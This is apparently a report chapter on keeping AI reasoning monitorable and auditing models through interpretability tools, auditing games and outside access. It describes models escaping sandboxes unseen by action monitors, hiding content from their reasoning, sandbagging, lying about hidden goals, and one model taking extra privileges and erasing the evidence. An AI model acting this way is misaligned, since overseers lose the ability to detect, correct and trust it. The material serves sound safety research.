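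The monitorability tax is the performance or money a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. Sometimes the developer can pay it entirely by spending more on computing. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power overall. If the larger model costs $1.00 per task and the smaller one $1.30, the tax is 30%. That would be far less than the hundredfold cost of a weight-sparse model, but enough to matter to a company that sells millions of tasks a day.

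The tax could grow much larger if latent reasoning proves much better, because models that reason in text might not catch up however much they write. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholar Christoph Winter firmly holds that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. Applying this to every product would be too strict, for the same reason that a general ban on opaque systems is. It is more persuasive for agents that can do irreversible damage, since developers have few other ways to learn what these agents are planning.

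A developer that accepts the drawbacks of keeping its model's reasoning readable may lose customers to one that does not. Davies and Bearman think shared disclosure would help, because each company could see whether its competitors were preserving readability too.

### What the AI Security Institute found in 2026

*Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and describes the chain of thought as the most informative signal monitors currently have. Watching an agent's actions provides a minimum level of oversight where harmful actions are obvious, but isn't enough alone. Methods that examine activations are promising but not yet mature enough to make up for a loss of readable reasoning. The report's ratings of likelihood and severity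 are its authors' judgements, so the number of ways it lists is weak evidence of how fast oversight will decline.

The experts disagreed on several points that affect how much a developer should pay for readability. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes four:

- *Whether latent reasoning will take over.* If it does, one of the best sources of evidence will disappear.
- *Whether watching and blocking actions is enough to prevent harm.* If it is, readable reasoning is less important.
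- *Whether "honeypots" provide meaningful evidence.* These are staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave before release.
- *Whether models trained to be honest about their reasoning will stay honest in real use.* If they do, this training could partly replace the evidence that comes from a model's need to write.

In AISI's December report on its tests of new models, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in these tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes.

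AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. The test measures how well models can omit content when told to, and AISI gave no figure for how often they do so without being told.

In a third experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the version with the weakest protections, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with 32% for another recent model, which AISI calls DERWENT, and less than 15% for earlier models. The Mythos figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with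 its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

The third result, about monitors that cannot read reasoning, weakens the case for monitoring actions alone. It therefore strengthens the case for keeping the reasoning readable, which the other two results suggest is getting harder. In another AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

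Other researchers have confirmed the jump in what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the tasks Astra completes half the time would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly as little as 8 minutes or as much as an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite. The same group had earlier forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

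### Why better models are harder to monitor

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looked for the causes. It measured how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can change what its chain of thought shows when asked (controllability). Both abilities should make monitoring harder.

They found that reasoning without text improves as a model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

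perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers are unlikely to stop trying to lower perplexity, because that is the main aim of the first stage of training. Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

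They acknowledge that neither measure is the same as monitorability. A model that can reason silently or hide a topic may not do so. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on which tasks the researchers used. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning. By September, according to Davies and Bearman, it rated GPT-6 Astra as substantially better at this than its predecessors. Google DeepMind found no such increase in Gemini 4 Argon compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, once it allowed for the length of the reasoning.

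If ordinary progress is the main reason a model's reasoning becomes less readable, a developer's duty includes measuring that decline and limiting what it lets the model do, as well as avoiding a few bad training practices. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks every frontier developer to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task its models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI already has. Outsiders could then estimate how readable the next model's reasoning will be before the model exists.

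### Commitments that an examiner could check

A developer could commit to publishing a monitorability score with every release. Guan and colleagues provide a way to calculate one, using tests in which a monitor must detect an outside influence, identify a step in the reasoning, or predict a property of the result. Their metric, *g-mean*², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero, because it clears no negative cases, while one that catches 90% of violations and clears 80% of innocent runs scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

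To compare two releases, the developer has to use the same monitor and the same tests, because a better monitor could hide a decline in how readable the model's reasoning is. To measure a drop in the catch rate from 90% to 85% with a five-point margin of error, the developer needs about 330 staged violations per model. It should also report how well the monitor does when it sees only the model's actions, because comparing the two results shows how much the reasoning helps.

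In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan and colleagues released most of their test data, so outsiders can repeat much of this work if they can see the reasoning. However, developers may tune their models to public tests, even unintentionally. Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing particular tests partly for this reason, which makes companies harder to compare. An examiner could get around the problem by running both the public tests and others that the developer has never seen.

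The developer could also promise to give notice of any architectural change that lets a model do more work without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research propose that developers report each model's opaque serial depth and have outsiders verify it. Developers would disclose much less by reporting this number than by fully describing the design. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan go further and would require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning preserves monitorability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already has a clause on less legible reasoning.

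The last commitment is to keep a record of any training on the reasoning text. For each training run, the record would list what the graders received, any length penalty, and any accidental exposure. Davies and Bearman doubt that outsiders can verify such information and expect companies to resist disclosing it because training methods are commercially sensitive. Both problems are smaller for an examiner who works inside the company. She could insert a distinctive phrase into some chains of thought and check that it never appears in what the graders receive.

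### What the laboratories have promised and done

OpenAI has the clearest policy on training. It aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally done so for several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy and said it was improving its internal processes. Outsiders still depend on OpenAI's own account of how much the error mattered.

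Since GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, OpenAI's successive system cards have also reported how much reading a model's reasoning helps its monitors. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September despite admitting in the system card to "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as The Stack reported. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and one of three safety researchers it dismissed the following month, wrote that this kind of monitoring had "no good substitute now". Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes, as OpenAI did with Astra.

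OpenAI has been less open about Astra's design. According to Davies and Bearman, news reports described Astra as a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* reports OpenAI's position that neither the architecture nor direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Outsiders cannot test that claim without details of the architecture and training.

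Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made more conditional promises about access. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to tell external evaluators about a model's architecture if this is highly relevant to a risk assessment, though it worries about leaks. Google DeepMind says it may let evaluators see raw reasoning where this is proportionate to a specific purpose. An examiner would struggle to show that either company had broken its promise, because each decides when its own condition applies. Both companies do publish results, and Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, although it still describes the model's reasoning as legible and informative.

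Davies and Bearman checked all three companies' public disclosures up to mid-October 2026. They gave each company full marks for reporting how much reasoning improves monitoring, and partial marks for outside access, readability, faithfulness and detection of harmful behaviour. The companies use different definitions and measurements, so their scores can't be compared directly.

Ordinary customers can check even less. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the full text. Anthropic offered several levels of detail, but its Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. Developers aren't justified in withholding the full text from a vetted examiner just because competitors could train their own models on it or because it sometimes contains dangerous information.

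None of these disclosures obliges a company to act when a score falls. A developer could strengthen its commitment by deciding in advance what it will do if monitors miss more than, say, 5% of staged violations. For example, it might keep using the previous model for its most sensitive work until it has another way to catch what the monitors miss.

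## Examining a trained model and measuring what is missed

As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, an examiner has more reason to look at their activations. Three common methods for interpreting activations are linear probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing. They support different conclusions, and the examiner has to confirm each one by changing something inside the model and seeing what happens.

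### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations. To build a probe for lying, researchers run the model on thousands of texts that they have labelled honest or dishonest, and record the activations at one layer. They then search for a set of weights that separates the two groups. For a text of *n* tokens, with activations *x*ⱼ at token *j*, the probe calculates

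*s* = (1/*n*) · Σ (*w* · *x*ⱼ) + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The first line multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, averages the totals over the text and adds a constant. The second converts this score to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the dishonest texts and close to 0 for the honest ones, and leaves the model unchanged. The examiner flags any text whose *p* is above a threshold she chose.

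Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged 1.5 and 0.5 over a text, and the probe had weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. The score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and *p* would be 0.82. She would flag the text at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind now uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model classifying the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned the probes. Attackers who adapt to the probes can still get past them.

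A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the property, at least for texts similar to its training data. But the researchers may have misnamed the property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes how this can happen with a "truth" probe. If the model is expected to answer truthfully in every training example, the true answer always matches the answer the task prescribes, and the probe could have learned to detect either one. To find out which it learned, an examiner has to test the probe where the two differ, such as on a task that requires a lie.

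The model may also carry the information without using it. To find out, the examiner can remove the probe's direction from each activation:

*x*′ = *x* − (*w* · *x* / ‖*w*‖²) · *w*

The probe then gives every input the same score. If the model's decisions also change, and removing an unrelated direction doesn't change them, the model was probably using the information. If the decisions stay the same, the result is less informative, because a network may store the same information in several ways.

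### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to list the concepts in an activation without anyone specifying them in advance. Reading neurons one at a time doesn't do this, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

An SAE is a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It converts an activation *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

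*f* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Training looks for the values of *W* and *b* that give the lowest loss:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* · Σ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. If *λ* is 0.1, a list of twelve features with a total strength of 20 and an error of 0.1 has a loss of 2.1. A list of three features with a total strength of 6 and an error of 0.5 has a loss of 1.1, so training pushes towards the shorter list even though it leaves out more of the activation. A higher *λ* makes the lists easier to read but less complete.

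People, or another AI model, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, but these labels can mislead. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) applied an SAE to an ordinary Llama model while it took capability tests. The most active feature had a label about explaining why the assistant "cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model had not refused anything.

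An examiner can therefore treat an active feature as a lead and test it by setting the feature to zero, or strengthening it, and checking whether the output changes as expected from its label. Finding no active feature is much weaker evidence, because the SAE may not have a feature for the concept she is worried about, and these gaps are hard to predict.

### Tracing a circuit from Dallas to Austin

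Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find out how a model's features combine to produce an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

The researchers first trained a stand-in for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million features that are easier to read. For the sentence they were studying, they copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and added a correction wherever the stand-in's results differed from the original's. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected later ones, discarded the weak links and grouped features with related meanings. In the resulting graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined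 with features for "capital" to favour the answer "Austin". The model also had a shortcut to the answer alongside this two-step route.

The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku itself. The "Texas" features weakened, those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "capital" features instead, it gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a version of the sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". They had grouped and named the features before these tests, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

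The experiment is good evidence that a "Texas" step contributed to this answer, but it doesn't show that the model answers other questions the same way. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A lender could not use a method with that success rate to give every refused applicant a reason, but an engineer could use it to investigate a recurring mistake.

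### Two games with planted flaws

Examiners can use interventions to confirm what they have found, but not to measure how much they have missed. Auditing games address this by having researchers plant a flaw in the model in advance. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model's hidden objective was to get high ratings from the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting their errors. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send inputs and read outputs, did not.

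The result supports deeper access, but it doesn't show how much the activations contributed, because the successful teams used several methods and could search the training data. The game also didn't include any models that were designed to look suspicious but had nothing wrong with them, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have reported a problem that didn't exist.

The UK AI Security Institute did measure this in its December 2025 game. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify which were sandbagging, that is, hiding their true ability, for example so that their developer underestimates how dangerous they are. The red team had trained two of the models to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a particular trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double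 negatives, to provoke false alarms.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three sound models and concluded that the only model fit to deploy was Cedar, which was a sandbagger. One of the sound models was a small Llama model padded with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected more from a model of the padded size, so it found the model's ordinary failures suspicious.

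The probes had pointed to Cedar, giving it high deception scores across many tests, but the team didn't trust the scores enough to rely on them. The probes also responded to double negatives, and the team had no clean way to correct for that.

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained them on a single correct solution to a test question and looked for unusually large improvements. This exposed Cedar, but the team still misclassified three of the five models. It cleared the other sandbagger, which it had previously flagged, and still suspected two of the sound models. Later analysis found that training on one example would have raised the other sandbagger's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it was underperforming. The team had run out of time to try this.

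AISI counts ten detection methods in the study, some of which the researchers tried only after they knew the answers. Fine-tuning worked best, but it also raised the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging by 10 points on one test, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. A developer that needs to know how dangerous a model could be can train it on worked examples and measure it again, without first determining whether it was sandbagging. This may work less well on a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals and resists the training.

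### Larger tests in 2026

A game with five models can't give a precise error rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

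With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using activations. SAEs provided little benefit overall. In one group of models, they raised the agent's success at finding a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two black-box tools raised it to 15. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

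Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might do better with the same tools.

Lie detection has produced more conflicting results. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, in which case it isn't lying. So they trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the belief they were hiding. One reasoned that its user was female, used feminine forms when translating her words into French, and then denied knowing her gender.

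A standard probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, but 0.52 on the 13 trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. A new probe, which read the activations as the model answered a follow-up question about whether it had lied, scored 0.65. An AI judge reading the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose lies showed in their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code behind a well-known 2025 result, which reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Correcting the error lowered the share of lies caught to 73%.

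Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven models of the same kind and one of their own. They trained probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts and read six layers of the model instead of one. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, was above 90% for five of the eight models. However, they did about as well without using activations, by asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

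A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most cases when few false alarms are allowed. The probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification by AI agents. It caught 56.8% of cases with the threshold set to allow 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% at 1%. An examiner who has to keep false alarms rare needs these detection rates.

| Test | Flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
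| Anthropic's hidden-objective game | 3 of 4 teams | Not tested with sound decoys |
| Taylor and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | 3 of 3 sound models |
| Taylor and colleagues, with fine-tuning | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | 2 of 3 sound models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 35.5% of runs | All models had planted flaws |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of runs | All models had planted flaws |
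| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 56.8% of falsifying runs | 2% of neutral turns |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% of falsifying runs | 1% of neutral turns |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, model acting on its hidden goal | 94% of denials | 2% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, same model in its other role | 2% of denials | 2% |

The last two rows come from a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with users of the free version. When the model denied having this goal, the probe caught the lie 94% of the time with business customers but only 2% of the time with free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it serves free users. An examiner who tested only the free version would have cleared a model that was misleading business customers.

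No single probe is likely to detect every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that most of the variation in their performance came from the instructions used to produce the training examples. Matching a probe to a known type of deception worked better than looking for a universal probe, which helps developers who know which type they are concerned about.

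Probes may be more useful for monitoring a model at work than for judging beforehand whether it is safe, because a monitoring probe only has to respond once the model acts on a hidden goal, not find the goal while it is dormant. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. On one large model, at a 1% false alarm rate, their best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the secret task began than an AI monitor that read only the agent's actions. They recommend probes for any risky deployment.

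### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

All these rates describe flaws that researchers planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks, including false beliefs about baking cakes and a preference for Italian food. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often whichever method was used.

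Some training methods produced quirks that were much harder for the examiners' tools to find. Most auditing games add quirks after the model's normal training. Quirks blended into that training were often harder to find, and quirks that one model had learned by copying another were generally even harder. A detection rate from an auditing game may well be too optimistic, therefore, though these models had only about a billion parameters and the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

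Researchers can try to make planted flaws more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking a flawed model for side effects as well as for the flaw itself, and finds that the results of these checks correlate with how easy the model is to audit. It also warns that researchers could optimise for the checks without making the flaw more natural.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for odd behaviour that had not been planted. The agents searched ordinary conversations and looked for causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it.

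The researchers then asked another AI model to predict which edits would change a behaviour. It had either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools that read activations, including an SAE. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games. Their output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it almost never indicated that one caused the other.

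The result suggests that a developer should try cheap experiments on the prompt first. A full investigation cost one or two dollars. For the refused loan applicant, changing one fact and rerunning the model may explain more than a list of active features. The result isn't evidence against interventions like the one that produced "Sacramento", because the predictor was not allowed to change the activations.

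### Internal evidence before a release

Anthropic has used evidence from activations to help assess several models before release. The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising that it was being tested.

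More recent audits have used natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Researchers train the two together to reduce the error in the rebuilt activation, so the description has to carry as much information as possible.

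The method helped researchers audit Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was convinced the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports two later cases. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found the model apparently reasoning about how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence, which the descriptions characterised as an attempt to avoid detection.

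Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as naming a particular king when the passage mentions only his dynasty. The rebuilt activations capture 60–80% of the variation in the originals, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this figure measures how closely lists of numbers match, not whether the English is true. The Russian case is convincing because the researchers later found the faulty data. The description of Mythos Preview's motive is harder to check, although the model's actions are consistent with it.

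In each case, the activations gave Anthropic a reason to distrust a test result or investigate a behaviour further, which is valuable when deciding whether to release a model. But a developer who treats a search that found nothing as grounds for release needs some idea of how often the search would find a problem if there were one.

### The dispute over assurance

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published discouraging results about SAEs in March 2025, after comparing them with linear probes at recognising harmful intent in users' requests. The probes worked well even on kinds of request missing from their training data, whereas classifiers built from SAE features did worse. The team reduced its work on SAEs and later that year gave up full reverse-engineering as its main aim.

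Defenders of SAEs can reply that the comparison favoured probes because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, whereas SAEs are supposed to find things nobody has thought of. That is their purpose, but later evidence that they achieve it is limited. AuditBench tested this use and found little benefit overall. Google DeepMind put its probes into Gemini, so the change of direction produced a working safeguard, though for a narrower problem.

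Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued more broadly in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current methods leave part of every activation unexplained, and that the evidence of deception might be in that part. An examiner who finds nothing can't easily tell an honest model from one whose deception she has missed. Methods that work on present models may also fail on more capable ones. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests solve the problem, since a capable deceptive model could pass them too, and he recommends combining several imperfect methods.

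Hollinsworth and colleagues found some evidence against the pessimistic view of scale. Their probes generally worked better on larger models and kept improving with more training data. But the same study also illustrates Nanda's second point. The probe that caught 94% of a model's lies in one role caught only 2% in another, a result that would not have alerted an examiner to the hidden goal.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that years of work on the mechanisms of neural networks had produced little of practical use, and that the reason might be fundamental. People understand complex systems such as the weather through large-scale patterns, without following every molecule. A model that takes up a terabyte may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather start from patterns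 across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and detect and control those.

Their argument is strong against the hope of understanding a whole model, but weaker against partial explanations, such as the one that let researchers change a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". It also doesn't support keeping internals closed, because their preferred approach, which is closer to a linear probe than to circuit tracing, also reads and alters activations.

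Controlling such patterns has its own problems. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed their models' activations towards honesty, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that detectors will be one of several tools that help auditors find problems. The "strong hope" is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a particular goal. They conclude that the weak hope is plausible and that the strong hope is well beyond current methods. Later results from Hollinsworth and colleagues make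 the weak hope considerably more plausible, but a detector that depends on which role the model is playing cannot yet support the strong hope.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and that a test catches 90% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 18 flawed models and 49 sound ones, or 67 in all. It clears 933, of which 2 are flawed. The table shows the results if the test catches fewer flawed models but raises just as many false alarms.

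| Flawed models the test catches | Models flagged | Flawed among those flagged | Models cleared | Flawed among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67 | 18 | 933 | 2 (0.2%) |
| 50% | 59 | 10 | 941 | 10 (1.1%) |
| 5% | 50 | 1 | 950 | 19 (2.0%) |

Before any test, a model has a 2% chance of being flawed. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.2% if it comes from the best test and to 1.1% if it comes from the middle one. A clean result from the last test leaves the chance at 2%, because that test flags flawed and sound models equally often. The probe did no better than that last test when Hollinsworth and colleagues' model was serving free users.

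Even with the best test, nearly three quarters of the flagged models are sound. A regulator that banned every flagged model would ban 49 sound models to stop 18 flawed ones. It would do better to treat a flag as a reason for a slower and more expensive examination.

The general formula, for a share *r* of flawed models, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *a*, is

chance that a cleared model is flawed = *r*(1 − *d*) / [*r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)]

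Nobody knows *r* for hidden objectives in frontier models. If 200 of the 1,000 models were flawed, the 90% test would clear 780, and 20 of those (2.6%) would be flawed. An examiner can avoid guessing *r* by reporting how much a clean result reduces the odds of a flaw. A clean result multiplies those odds by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *a*), which is about 0.11 for the 90% test and 0.53 for the 50% test. Passing the 90% test therefore divides the odds by more than nine, while passing the 50% test only roughly halves them.

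A developer reporting a clean result from the 50% test could truthfully say that 98.9% of the models that pass are sound. This would be misleading, because 98% of the models were sound before testing, so the test adds less than one percentage point.

The detection rate is an estimate. Auditors who found all ten planted objectives could still have a miss rate of 26%. They would then clear about 936 of the original 1,000 models, and about 5 of those would be flawed instead of 2. The number of flawed models cleared would be higher if real flaws are harder to find than planted ones, as Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest they may be.

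The value of a test also depends on how the developer responds when it flags a model. Suppose the developer adjusts each flagged model until it passes. The test has been useful if the adjustments remove the flaws. But if they only hide the flaws from the test, all 1,000 models pass and 20 are still flawed. A pass is then no evidence that a model is sound, even though the test originally caught 90% of flawed models. The examiner should withhold some tests from the developer and ask how many earlier versions of the model failed before this one passed.

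## Giving outside examiners access to the internals

Examiners can keep their tests secret from a developer only if they work for someone else, but they still need the developer's permission to probe a commercial model's activations. Orgad and colleagues note that researchers often study internals because they worry about the most powerful models, yet most of their methods need weights and activations, which the developers of those models usually keep private. Unless developers give outsiders access, the public has to rely on the developers' own reports of what they found in the internals.

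### What each level of access can establish

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits. At the time, publicly known outside audits of the leading private models had relied almost entirely on such access. Some developers wanted to keep audits limited in this way. While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

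An examiner who sees only outputs can prove that a fault exists, but can't prove that there are none. Her results also depend on which version she tests. If a model doesn't explain how to make a toxin, it may lack the knowledge, its training may make it refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. She can tell these apart if the developer gives her a version without safety training and lets her switch off the filters. The developer can do both without revealing any weights.

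Token probabilities let an outside examiner measure outputs too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a harmful answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.4. The chance of the whole answer is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. She would need nearly 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once, but she can calculate its probability in a single pass if she can think of the wording. The full reasoning text also helps her distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is deliberately underperforming.

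With access to activations, outside examiners can use the probes and interventions that researchers use to examine trained models, and with gradients they can search for failures much faster. For an image classifier, a gradient shows how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, so an examiner can adjust all the pixels at once towards a mistake. Without access to gradients, she could estimate them by changing one pixel at a time, but a single step on a 10,000-pixel image would take 10,001 queries. Text is harder to adjust gradually, but she can alter a language model's activations directly. This can expose failures for which nobody has found a prompt, though no prompt may ever cause some of them.

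Casper and colleagues give the example of an examiner who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If she sees only outputs, she can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users only on the questions she thinks of. Access to activations also lets her train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe fails, the model is probably not tailoring its answers to their politics. A better probe might still succeed, but this evidence depends less on her choice of questions.

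Fine-tuning brings out abilities that safety training has suppressed. This matters most for models that customers can modify, because researchers have almost entirely undone some models' safety training with a small number of harmful examples. An examiner gains little by holding a copy of the weights. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, an examiner who can run any process on a model through the developer's interface can't copy the weights but can use every testing technique available to someone who has them.

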